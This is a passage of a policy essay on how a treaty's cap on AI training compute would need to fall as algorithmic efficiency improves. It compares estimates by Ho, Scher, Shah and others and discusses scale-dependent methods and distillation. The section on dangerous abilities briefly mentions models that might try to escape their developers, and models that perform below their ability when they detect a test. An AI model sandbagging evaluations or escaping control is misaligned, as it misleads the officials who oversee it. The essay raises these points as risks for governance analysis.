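To set a compute cap this way, officials need to know how horizons depend on compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker treat the horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, and assume that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Since compute and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, each doubling of the horizon would take twice as long.

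That would help a cap, since restricting compute would also lower G, but a limit on single training runs still allows any number of small experiments. The model also excludes by assumption the case that many supporters of a cap fear most, in which AI keeps improving its own methods without more compute.

### Why two measures give two caps

Suppose that matching the reference model takes 10^26 FLOP today, and that each year better methods halve the compute needed to match its loss but cut the compute needed to match its benchmark score by a factor of five, because RL improves faster than pre-training. (These rates are made up.) After three years, the cap would be 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP if it holds loss fixed and 8 × 10^23 FLOP if it holds the benchmark score fixed. Negotiators who had agreed to freeze the frontier, and agreed on all the data, could still propose caps that differ by a factor of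 about 16 because they chose different measures.

This has happened with OpenAI's models, whose loss barely moved between 2023 and late 2025 while their index values kept rising. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's best index values began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. A freeze based on GPT-4o's loss would have allowed o3, which a freeze based on GPT-4o's benchmark scores would have blocked.

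In 2026 the difference reversed. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Techkoll (2026), in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching acceleration. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens when working on a problem. If so, progress in that skill could have raised benchmark scores while loss did not change, and slower progress in it could now be hiding some of the gains in pre-training.

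Officials can't use these curves to decide how fast to lower a cap, because the curves don't show how much compute was used to train each model. If OpenAI's loss fell faster only because its training runs got bigger, the compute needed for a given loss may be falling no faster than before. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, and anyone negotiating a cap should want to see it too.

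Negotiators could calculate a cap from each measure and adopt the lowest. That is the right choice for someone who wants no improvement of any kind, but it gives up more of AI's benefits, and one faulty measure could push the cap far too low. People with a narrower goal can choose a narrower measure. If the danger is automated AI research, time horizons on research tasks seem more relevant than a general index, and a good deal more relevant than loss. Negotiators should make the choice before anyone knows which measure will give the highest cap. Otherwise, companies and governments will argue for whichever measure lets them train the biggest models.

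### What ten times more effective compute buys

If two measures give caps that differ by a factor of ten, it helps to know how much better a model trained at the higher cap would be. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has tried to estimate this for AI that already matches top human experts. He guesses that if developers divide the gain in one plausible way, ten times more effective compute would give them three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times faster and ranking 20 times higher among human professionals. For example, an AI as good as the 1,000th-best software engineer would become as good as the 50th-best.

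Rank stops making sense once an AI is better than everyone, so Greenblatt prefers standard deviations, a measure of how spread out people's abilities are within a profession. He estimates a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute, with "huge error bars". Some of the evidence comes from exams. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, and scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on the law school admission test but only 0.5 higher on the SAT. Other comparisons suggest larger gains per tenfold increase, perhaps 2 to 6 standard deviations from the relationship between brain size and IQ, and 2 to 4 from the Go program AlphaGo Zero.

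If officials forget to lower the cap, it becomes ten times too loose in about two years at G = 3, or in one year at G = 10. On Greenblatt's estimate, a tenfold error would turn a very good AI researcher into one of the best in the world. The estimate is speculative, as he says, and the gains could be much smaller in fields where extra ability doesn't help much.

Running more copies of a model, or running it faster, would hardly change any of the three measures, because they mostly track whether a model succeeds, not how quickly or cheaply. A freeze on benchmark scores could therefore permit AI that does the same work at a tenth of the cost, which would defeat the purpose of a freeze meant to protect jobs.

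### From a score to a dangerous ability

None of these measures shows whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or would try to escape from its developer. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and METR measured time horizons mainly on software tasks, so officials have to infer dangerous abilities from results on other tasks.

A 50% success rate can be the wrong standard, too. An employer may have little use for a model that completes a task one time in twenty, but an attacker who can try 100 times would almost certainly succeed if the attempts were independent. Attempts often aren't independent, though. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so trying again would help only with the remaining third. Officials who want to know what an attacker could do need results from repeated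 attempts, not just the average success rate.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. If a model performs below its ability during tests for this reason, its benchmark score and time horizon will both be too low, and officials will set the cap too high.

Even if a score were perfectly accurate, we couldn't tell from it which abilities a model has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss curve. Pachocki can say that groundbreaking mathematics began at about 0.76 because OpenAI has already trained such a model. He writes that he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70, and that people may not be testing for it today.

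## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

After negotiators choose a measure of capability, they need to know how quickly the compute required to reach a given score is falling. The range Barnett cites, 3 to 60, is wide partly because the researchers behind it used different data and methods, and partly because they were answering different questions.

Nobody can observe G directly, so researchers infer it from models' scores, release dates and estimated training compute. One approach is to fit a statistical model in which capability depends on compute and time, and to credit better methods with any improvement that the growth in compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth left over after accounting for labor and capital. What is left over also includes any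 errors in the compute figures. The other approach is to pick a score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through those models. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls the two approaches "fancy statistics" and "lines on a graph".

### The older figure of 3 times a year

For a long time, the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 3 a year. It comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still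 gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, citing a 2024 study.

That range is too narrow. With updated data, the interval for the same estimate runs from 1.5 to 64. Ho also points out that the model treated every company's methods as equally good at any one time, which is clearly false. Ho adds that the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The data end before reasoning models appeared, and the paper deliberately left out gains from post-training. The estimate is a reasonable account of pre-training in that period, but a poor guide to what a cap has to offset now.

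### The Rosetta Stone calculation

Ho and colleagues made a newer estimate in 2025, using their combined benchmark scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They assume that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The number k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by db/dt a year and C has to stay the same, ln(F) must fall by (db/dt) / k. The compute needed therefore shrinks each year by a factor of

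G = exp((db/dt) / k)

To estimate k, they needed models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe. They found three suitable families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times more compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Once k is known, b is the part of any model's score that compute doesn't explain. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

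G = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

If the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, a cap that starts at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 5 × 10^23 FLOP after three to hold capability constant.

An error in k affects this result twice. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year in total, and Tadepalli cites growth in their training compute of 4.5 times a year, which adds 1.5 to ln(F). Compute therefore explains 1.5 × k of the yearly gain, and methods explain the rest. If k is too high, compute gets credit for some of the progress in methods, which makes db/dt too low. Dividing by the same k then lowers the answer again. Putting the two steps together gives

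ln(G) = 0.55 / k − 1.5

| k | Where it comes from | G | Cap after three years, starting at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | LLaMA 3.1 | 22 | 10^22 |
| 0.168 | Average of the three families | 5.9 | 5 × 10^23 |
| 0.18 | LLaMA | 4.7 | 9 × 10^23 |
| 0.20 | LLaMA 2 | 3.5 | 2.4 × 10^24 |

Ho and colleagues estimated b separately for each family, which gave values of G of 20 for LLaMA 3.1, 5 for LLaMA and 4 for LLaMA 2. So the choice between two sets of four models from the same company changes the three-year cap by a factor of about 250. They were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Their overall range for G is 1 to 50.

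They also repeated the calculation for the models with the highest b at each date, which got the most out of their compute but weren't necessarily the most capable. That gave a G of about 9, with a range from 3 to 40. The figure of 9 is better for setting a cap, because the cap has to restrain even the developer who needs the least compute.

### Scher's estimate and Shah's objections

Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, got much higher numbers in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to measure how fast that minimum fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year. An average weighted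 by Scher's judgment of which levels had the best data was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The individual lines give very different rates. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 a year at an index score of 50, and by a factor of 30,000 a year at 45. The line for 45 begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute, but a week is too short for training to have become ten times more efficient.

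Scher also compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on the tests with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or one-eleventh of the compute. That is equivalent to about a 46-fold reduction per year. The newer model generated about seven times as many tokens on the tests, but it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, compared with 72 billion for the older one, so it also probably needed less computation to answer.

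Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, raised several objections in a public exchange with Scher. He first argued that two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, were driving the result. Their developers were widely believed to have made up for weak methods with a lot of compute, so almost any competent successor would look like a breakthrough. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. Shah accepted that his objection had been wrong, though he thought the average had fallen considerably for the removal of only two models.

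Shah also argued that nobody should trust a method whose answers range from barely above 1 to more than 19,000 depending on choices that shouldn't matter much. Scher agreed that no particular number deserved much confidence, but replied that even the lower results were generally above Scher's previous estimate of 3. This seems a fair reply on whether G is above 3, but it doesn't help much with whether G is 10 or 60, which someone setting a cap needs to know.

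Another objection was that the method overestimates how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Newer models are more likely than older ones to have been tuned for benchmarks, to have seen the test questions during training, and to reason at length before answering. Scher answered that training models to reason is itself a better method, just as the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) was. Shah responded that training compute used to be a good proxy for the total compute needed to get a result, but no longer is when models use more computation on their answers. For a compute cap, Scher's view of reasoning is more useful, since the cap limits only training. Tuning for benchmarks does bias the estimate, because it makes a newer model look as capable as an older one when it isn't.

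By the end of the exchange the two were not far apart. Shah agreed that 3 is too low for this kind of progress, and both made forecasts. In September 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. They predicted the least compute with which any model would reach 65 by September 29, 2026:

| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied G |
|---|---|---|---|
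| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20 |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13 |

The date has passed, but nobody seems to have published the figures needed to check the forecasts: compute estimates for the small models of 2026, and scores on the index as it stood when the forecasts were made. The research list on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page includes no new overall estimate of G after February 2026. Even a check might not have shown which forecast was better, because Shah's whole interval lies inside Scher's. Shah also expected the result to overstate real progress, for the reasons above.

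### Three answers from one dataset

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its data can support a G of 3.5, 6 or 60.

The lowest figure, about 3.5 times a year, is for the field as a whole. Methods shared across companies made training 7.5 times more efficient between the first part of the period and the last. The other two figures are for the least compute used to train a model that reached a fixed, low score. Over a little more than two years, that amount fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, or about 6 a year, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 with small developers included, or about 60 a year.

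A cap applies to everyone, so it has to track the model that reaches a given capability with the least compute. But that minimum is easily distorted, because a single model can set the whole trend if its compute figure is understated or it was trained to do well on that particular test. Mertens and colleagues found that, even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times more from their compute than those at the 10th. Some of the apparent fall in the minimum may therefore come from having more models to choose from.

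Ho's best guess, published in February 2026, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The estimate covers all training compute, including post-training. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess might change from one day to the next, but trusts its rough size because different approaches all give a factor of several per year. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a standard knowledge test, which implies a factor of 2 to 5 per year.

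| Estimate | Data | G per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Combined benchmarks, to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Combined benchmarks, to 2025 | 9 | 3–40 |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 20 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Judgment from earlier studies | 10 | 2–50 |

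### Why the estimates differ

Tadepalli finds that estimates of the rate differ by an order of magnitude. Expressed as G, the four he compares are 3.2 from the price of running models, 2.7 from pre-training, 2.5 from image recognition, and 1.1 from language-model improvements whose benefit doesn't depend on the scale of training. His weighted average is about 2.5. He gives half the weight to the price of running models because he wants to know whether AI research could speed itself up, which depends on that price. Someone setting a limit on training therefore shouldn't use his average directly. The estimate based on running costs comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with better methods accounting for a factor of about 3.

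Part of the disagreement is about data. If efficiency improved 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doubts that differences in design could explain a gain that large, which is one reason to credit better data. Companies now filter their data heavily, pay experts to write more, and generate text with other models, all with particular tasks in mind. Such data helps more on exams than on predicting ordinary text, so estimates based on benchmarks tend to be higher than estimates based on loss.

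*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes the most skeptical view. It argues that, apart from the Transformer and its proper tuning, better learning algorithms have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018. One of its examples is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and cost about 600 times less to train seven years later. The post guesses that this saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from using the hardware better, 5 from learning algorithms and 8 from data. A cap on training compute limits the number of operations, so only the last two factors are relevant. Together they cut the compute needed by a factor of 40 over the seven years, or about 1.7 a year. The breakdown is rough, and its author has no experience of training language models, but it illustrates how far a fall in cost can overstate G.

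Post-training can make estimates of G too low or too high. The 2024 paper excludes it, which makes G too low for current models. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times more compute. Later studies capture some of these gains but mostly leave out the compute used to produce them. Scher thinks this compute was under 10% of pre-training compute for the vast majority of models in the data, with Grok 4 an exception. If developers now use much more compute for post-training, studies that count the gains but not the compute will overstate G.

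The biggest practical problem is developers' secrecy about training compute. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that is a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. Gaps in the data can also hide an early, efficient model. Scher notes that OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first, plausibly with less compute, and including it would have made that trend line less steep. Shah expects the gaps to make estimates too low on the whole. Errors in the compute figures don't cancel out, because a method that looks for the model with the least compute will pick out any model whose figure is too low. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave a rate of 200 times a year because of a couple of wrong entries.

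### Catch-up and frontier progress

Most of these studies measure catch-up progress rather than frontier progress, which is how much the best attainable model improves when compute stays the same. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well old methods would have performed in a huge training run, and usually nobody tried one.

Catch-up is probably faster, because once one company reaches a new level, its rivals know that it's possible and often have some idea how. They can also distill the leading model. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) describes a distilled 8-billion-parameter model that scored 86% on a mathematics competition, slightly above a 235-billion-parameter model that reportedly took nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. That ratio can't include all the compute that went into both models. The larger one has only 29 times as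 many parameters, so it would have needed about 2,000 times as much data to account for the rest. The figure presumably leaves out most of the small model's own pre-training, as well as the training of the model it learned from. If an agreement counted compute this way, its cap would be nearly useless.

The right estimate of G therefore depends on how the agreement counts compute for distilled models. If developers must add the large model's compute to the small one's, officials should use estimates that exclude distilled models, as the main results of Ho and colleagues do. Otherwise, they should use estimates that include them, as Scher does. Developers often don't disclose whether a model is distilled, so it's hard to exclude distilled models reliably. Ho and colleagues got similar results with distilled models included, which suggests that distillation isn't the main reason their estimate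 is above 3.

The compute needed for a given capability appears to be falling more slowly at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains 80–90% of the performance of the best models, whose training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines the highest scores that models achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute. Score limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones on four of six benchmarks, though in mathematics the limit kept rising. However, the estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that, with compute held fixed, better methods would produce a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in about three and a half years.

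### Which rate each goal needs

If a freeze at the current frontier is meant to stop other developers from matching the reference model, it depends on catch-up progress. For that purpose, a G of about 10 seems most reasonable given the evidence up to 2025. Ho's guess, the Rosetta Stone figure for the most efficient models and Shah's forecast are all close to 10.

If the freeze only has to stop anyone from training anything better than the reference model, the catch-up rate of 10 may be too high. Ho notes that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without making higher ones possible at the same compute. A developer could match the reference model with a hundredth of the original compute and still be unable to surpass it with a tenth. The formula for a freeze relies on larger runs producing better models, which isn't always true of distilled models. Using the catch-up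 rate anyway is the cautious choice, but it lowers the cap faster than this narrower goal requires.

To set a cap that keeps models below a danger threshold, officials need the rate of catch-up progress if some model has already crossed the threshold, as Mythos arguably has for hacking. If no model has, they need to know how fast the compute for an unreached capability is falling, which nobody has observed. The rate of frontier progress is the closest substitute. If the compute needed is falling by a factor of 3 per year and officials instead use Scher's catch-up estimate of 20 per year, the cap will be 44 times lower than necessary after two years.

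Relying on the slower rate is risky because it could change suddenly. One discovery on the scale of reasoning models could use up a tenfold margin. If a secret project or a country outside the agreement crossed the threshold, others could start learning from its model, and the compute they needed would begin to fall at the faster catch-up rate.

Holding risk constant requires accounting for the rates of both frontier progress and catch-up progress. Frontier progress affects whether any permitted training run reaches a dangerous capability for the first time, and catch-up progress affects how many actors can reproduce that capability afterward.

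### Faster progress in 2026

All of these estimates rely on models released by the end of 2025, and progress has probably sped up since. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The faster fall in OpenAI's loss that Cotra and Denain describe also suggests that progress has sped up, though bigger training runs could explain some of it.

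If methods alone improved twice as fast, each year would bring two years' worth of gains, so G would be squared, rising from 3 to 9 or from 10 to 100. METR's estimate doesn't establish that G has risen this much, because it covers progress from all sources, including growth in compute. But if G did reach 100, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 within a year.

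## Whether efficiency gains shrink as the cap falls

The formulas so far assume that a better method cuts the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs, which isn't true of every method. Researchers call an improvement scale-dependent if its gain grows with training compute. Such a method might cut the compute needed by a factor of ten at 10^26 FLOP but only three at 10^24. A falling cap pushes developers toward smaller runs, where the method helps them less, so the cap would not have to fall as far as the formulas imply to cancel the gain.

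Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the compute needed for a given capability might be falling faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. They had too little data to check, so they estimated G by assuming that the rate is the same at every scale.

### The Transformer and the LSTM

The best evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study that retrained old designs instead of comparing published models. Before the Transformer, leading language models were usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time. The researchers trained small models of both kinds, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, on the same web text and compared how much compute they needed to reach the same loss. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 ×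 10^16 FLOP. A November 2026 revision changes these factors to 7.9 and 29, so the Transformer's advantage still grows with compute.

On the original figures, the Transformer's advantage grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The team found one other change that helps more at larger scales, a new rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Until 2022, developers followed a rule that made large models too big for their data. The team calculated that correcting this reduces the compute needed at the frontier by nearly a factor of ten, but makes little difference at 10^20 FLOP.

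Most other improvements were small and hardly depended on scale. When the team reversed four refinements made to the Transformer since 2017 together, the compute needed rose by a factor of only 1.3, although separate tests of the four had implied a factor of 3.6. Negotiators therefore can't estimate G by multiplying the gains that individual papers report.

The team estimated that, in total, the methods of 2025 were 21,400 times as efficient as an LSTM at the frontier's scale. The two scale-dependent changes account for 91% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The paper's lead author, Gundlach, estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the total gain at a fixed 10^18 FLOP was only 155-fold.

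The larger number, for frontier training at about 10^23 FLOP, is much less certain than the experiments behind it. The team's biggest runs used about 10^18 FLOP, and its LSTM runs used less than 10^17. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, because the strength of the scale dependence might change with scale. The revised paper halves the estimated gain up to 2023, from 6,930 to 3,360, and gives a range of 485 to 35,860. Today's frontier, at around 10^26 FLOP, is another three orders of magnitude beyond the extrapolation.

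If the result is roughly right, some of the measured progress in methods was really due to growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example. Suppose switching to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of N at the scale of 2018 and by 10N at the scale of 2025. A study that tracked efficiency over time would find a tenfold improvement, even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

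### A formula with shrinking gains

Suppose new methods save g orders of magnitude of compute a year at the starting scale, and β fewer for each order of magnitude by which the cap has come down. If the total cut after t years is x orders of magnitude, the new methods save (g − βx) × t orders of magnitude at the scale of the largest permitted run. To hold capability constant, the cut has to equal this saving:

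x = (g − βx) × t

Solving for x gives

x = g t / (1 + β t)

When β is zero, this is the earlier formula, with g equal to the base-10 logarithm of G. If g = 1 (G = 10) and β = 0.2, the cap has to fall by 1.9 orders of magnitude after three years, compared with 3 orders of magnitude when β is zero. The table shows other values of β for the same g and a cap that starts at 10^26 FLOP.

| β | Cut after three years (orders of magnitude) | Cap after three years | Cut after five years (orders of magnitude) | Cap after five years |
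|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 3.5 | 3 × 10^22 | 6.7 | 2.1 × 10^19 |
| 0 | 3 | 10^23 | 5 | 10^21 |
| 0.04 | 2.7 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 | 6.8 × 10^21 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 4.9 × 10^23 | 3.3 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 | 3.2 × 10^23 |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows β for methods that don't exist yet. β could even be negative if future methods help small runs more than large ones.

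Past efficiency gains give a very rough value for β. The original paper's estimates imply that, up to 2023, efficiency grew by a factor of 2.23 a year at the frontier, then at about 10^22 FLOP, and Gundlach calculates a factor of 1.58 a year at 10^18 FLOP. These rates are 0.35 and 0.20 orders of magnitude a year, at scales about four orders of magnitude apart, so β was around 0.04. Each tenfold cut in compute reduced the yearly saving by about a tenth. If the same proportion held when g is 1, β would be about 0.1.

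The correction can also be applied twice by mistake. In the formula, g is the saving for a run that stays at its starting size. Catch-up studies track the least compute that reaches a fixed score, so the runs they compare get smaller over time, and their results already include any loss of efficiency gains at smaller scales. Suppose such a study finds that the compute needed fell by an average of 10 times a year over two years, and β is 0.2. Then g must have been 1.4, not 1, and the cut needed after three years is 2.6 orders of magnitude. The cap would be about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is closer to the uncorrected 10^23 than to the 1.3 × 10^24 in the table.

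### Whether a hard cap would work better than expected

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that a hard cap on training runs would be more effective than its supporters have assumed. If much of the threefold yearly efficiency gain that Scher and colleagues cite came from methods that help more as runs get bigger, the gain would have been slower had runs stayed the same size. Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute was growing, but would have doubled only every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers, which can't be repeated. The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would be less necessary if there were less progress to offset.

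A cap might also prevent people from discovering scale-dependent methods. An idea that cuts the compute needed for a huge run by a factor of 100 may look unremarkable in a small run, or even make a small model worse. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the largest advances in language models needed a lot of compute to develop and test. This is compatible with the earlier finding that most past innovations could have been developed under caps, because a few innovations account for most of the gain.

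But "a lot of compute" can still be far below a cap. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow experiments a million times larger than the biggest ones in *On the Origin*, where the team could see the Transformer's advantage growing at around 10^16 FLOP (admittedly with hindsight). Josephson also describes DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. DeepSeek-V3's most important methods work best at scale, and they worked well in a run only a few times larger than MIRI would permit.

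Methods that help at every model size would keep improving under a cap too. In Josephson's experiments on a model with 165 million parameters, three such methods together gave a 3.5-fold saving, although one of them, FlashAttention, mainly saves time rather than operations.

Forethought's argument works well against the older estimate of 3 times a year, which came from models whose compute was growing. It is weaker against the catch-up estimates of about 10 times a year. Those compare recent models, nearly all of them Transformers, at a fixed level of capability, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the result. Mertens and colleagues find that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier, the reverse of what you would expect if the gains came only from scale-dependent methods. Distillation and the large number of small models probably explain some of this, but whoever sets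 a cap has to deal with those as well.

As a counterpoint to its own argument, Forethought also says that if different methods become useful at different scales, the rate of progress observed while compute grew to 10^26 FLOP is a poor guide to the rate after compute stops growing. The future rate could be higher or lower. One commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post presenting the paper, similarly argues that if two changes produced 91% of the progress, nobody knows what a third would do.

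### Methods since the Transformer

For a cap that starts now, β depends on how new methods compare with today's, not with an LSTM. *On the Origin* estimates that the newest models' advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year as compute increases, but on the paper's assumptions their advantage over ordinary Transformers is a constant factor of 2.

That factor of 2 is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and it may well be too low. Forethought cites a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP from one study and 20 at 10^20 from another. The gain keeps growing with compute in both studies, but their estimates of its size differ substantially. A commenter on the LessWrong post cites a third study, in which the gain is 3 when an eighth of the model is active and 6 when a thirty-second is, provided that developers also use more data for each active parameter.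 The revised version of *On the Origin* leaves the question to future work. Mixture-of-experts models are already common, so their past gains don't directly change a future cap, but those gains are some evidence that methods newer than the Transformer can be scale-dependent too.

Gundlach found less sign of this in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Efficiency improved by about 1.6 times a year. The gains looked similar for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger for the smaller ones. But the contest rewards tricks that work on small models, and it fixes the data and the model size, which rules out some of the changes most likely to depend on scale.

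Better data could raise or lower β. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* attributes much of the improvement in training efficiency from 2019 to 2024 to better collection and filtering of text, but warns that this undervalues work on the models themselves. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small amounts of compute but hurt at large ones. If gains from data generally follow this pattern, β is negative and the cap has to fall faster than the simple formula implies. Gundlach describes a less regular pattern, in which the savings from a better dataset are large at first, then level off, then grow again.

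Post-training is the biggest gap in the evidence, because nobody has measured how its gains depend on compute the way *On the Origin* did for pre-training. The gains plausibly depend on scale, because a model that almost never succeeds at a task gives reinforcement learning few successes to reinforce. Forethought thinks they probably depend strongly on scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence. Epoch AI similarly suggests that training a model to reason would have been a waste of time at the scale of GPT-2 but became valuable at the scale of GPT-4.

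If the gains from post-training require a minimum scale, the formula describes them badly. Lowering the cap would have little effect on them until it reached that minimum, and then they would disappear quickly. Developers might get around the minimum by distilling a larger model, unless the agreement counts that model's compute too.

### What it changes for each goal

For a freeze at the current frontier, a positive β allows a higher cap and means less lost value, but assuming that β is positive is risky. If officials assume β is 0.2 and it is actually zero, the cap will be 13 times too high after three years. Anyone who wants no improvement at all should assume β is zero until there is evidence about new methods at the scales the agreement permits.

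If efficiency gains are smaller at lower compute, a low fixed cap such as MIRI's would delay dangerous models for longer. In the earlier example, with a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a danger threshold of 10^27, the largest permitted run reached the threshold in three years at G = 10. If new methods cut the compute needed by one order of magnitude a year at 10^26 FLOP but β is 0.2, they cut it by only 0.6 orders of magnitude a year at 10^24, and the run reaches the threshold in five years.

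Under the same assumption, a safety margin protects less against cheating, because extra operations add more capability when methods are scale-dependent. Suppose a cap starts at 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the compute needed to reach the threshold, and then falls just fast enough to hold capability constant. With g = 1 and β = 0.2, a developer could reach the threshold after three years by using about 4 times the cap, rather than 10 times. A margin meant to cover operations that inspectors miss would therefore have to be larger from the start.

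Holding risk constant involves a similar trade-off. *On the Origin* infers that developers with large budgets have gained much more from new methods than developers with small budgets, which would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities to groups with little compute. But a government that abandoned the agreement would also gain more. In the same example, the cap falls by a factor of 75 over three years. Returning to runs of 10^26 FLOP would multiply effective compute by 1,000, compared with a 75-fold increase in compute itself.

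Scale dependence does the most harm to a plan that lets compute rise. Forethought says that AI 2040's Plan A would take the largest training runs from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing research on methods. If research restrictions hold progress to a factor of 2 a year at 10^26 FLOP, and β is 0.04, the same research would save a factor of about 3.5 a year at 10^32. The restrictions would also be harder to maintain, since larger runs make good methods more obvious. Forethought gives the example of a Transformer, which might now beat an LSTM by a factor of 1,000 if built well and by 100 even if built badly, so it would be very hard to keep people from noticing the advantage. Methods that people discover while the cap is high will still be known if governments later lower it, so the cap may then have to fall further than if it had never risen.

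## How uncertainty changes the cap under each goal

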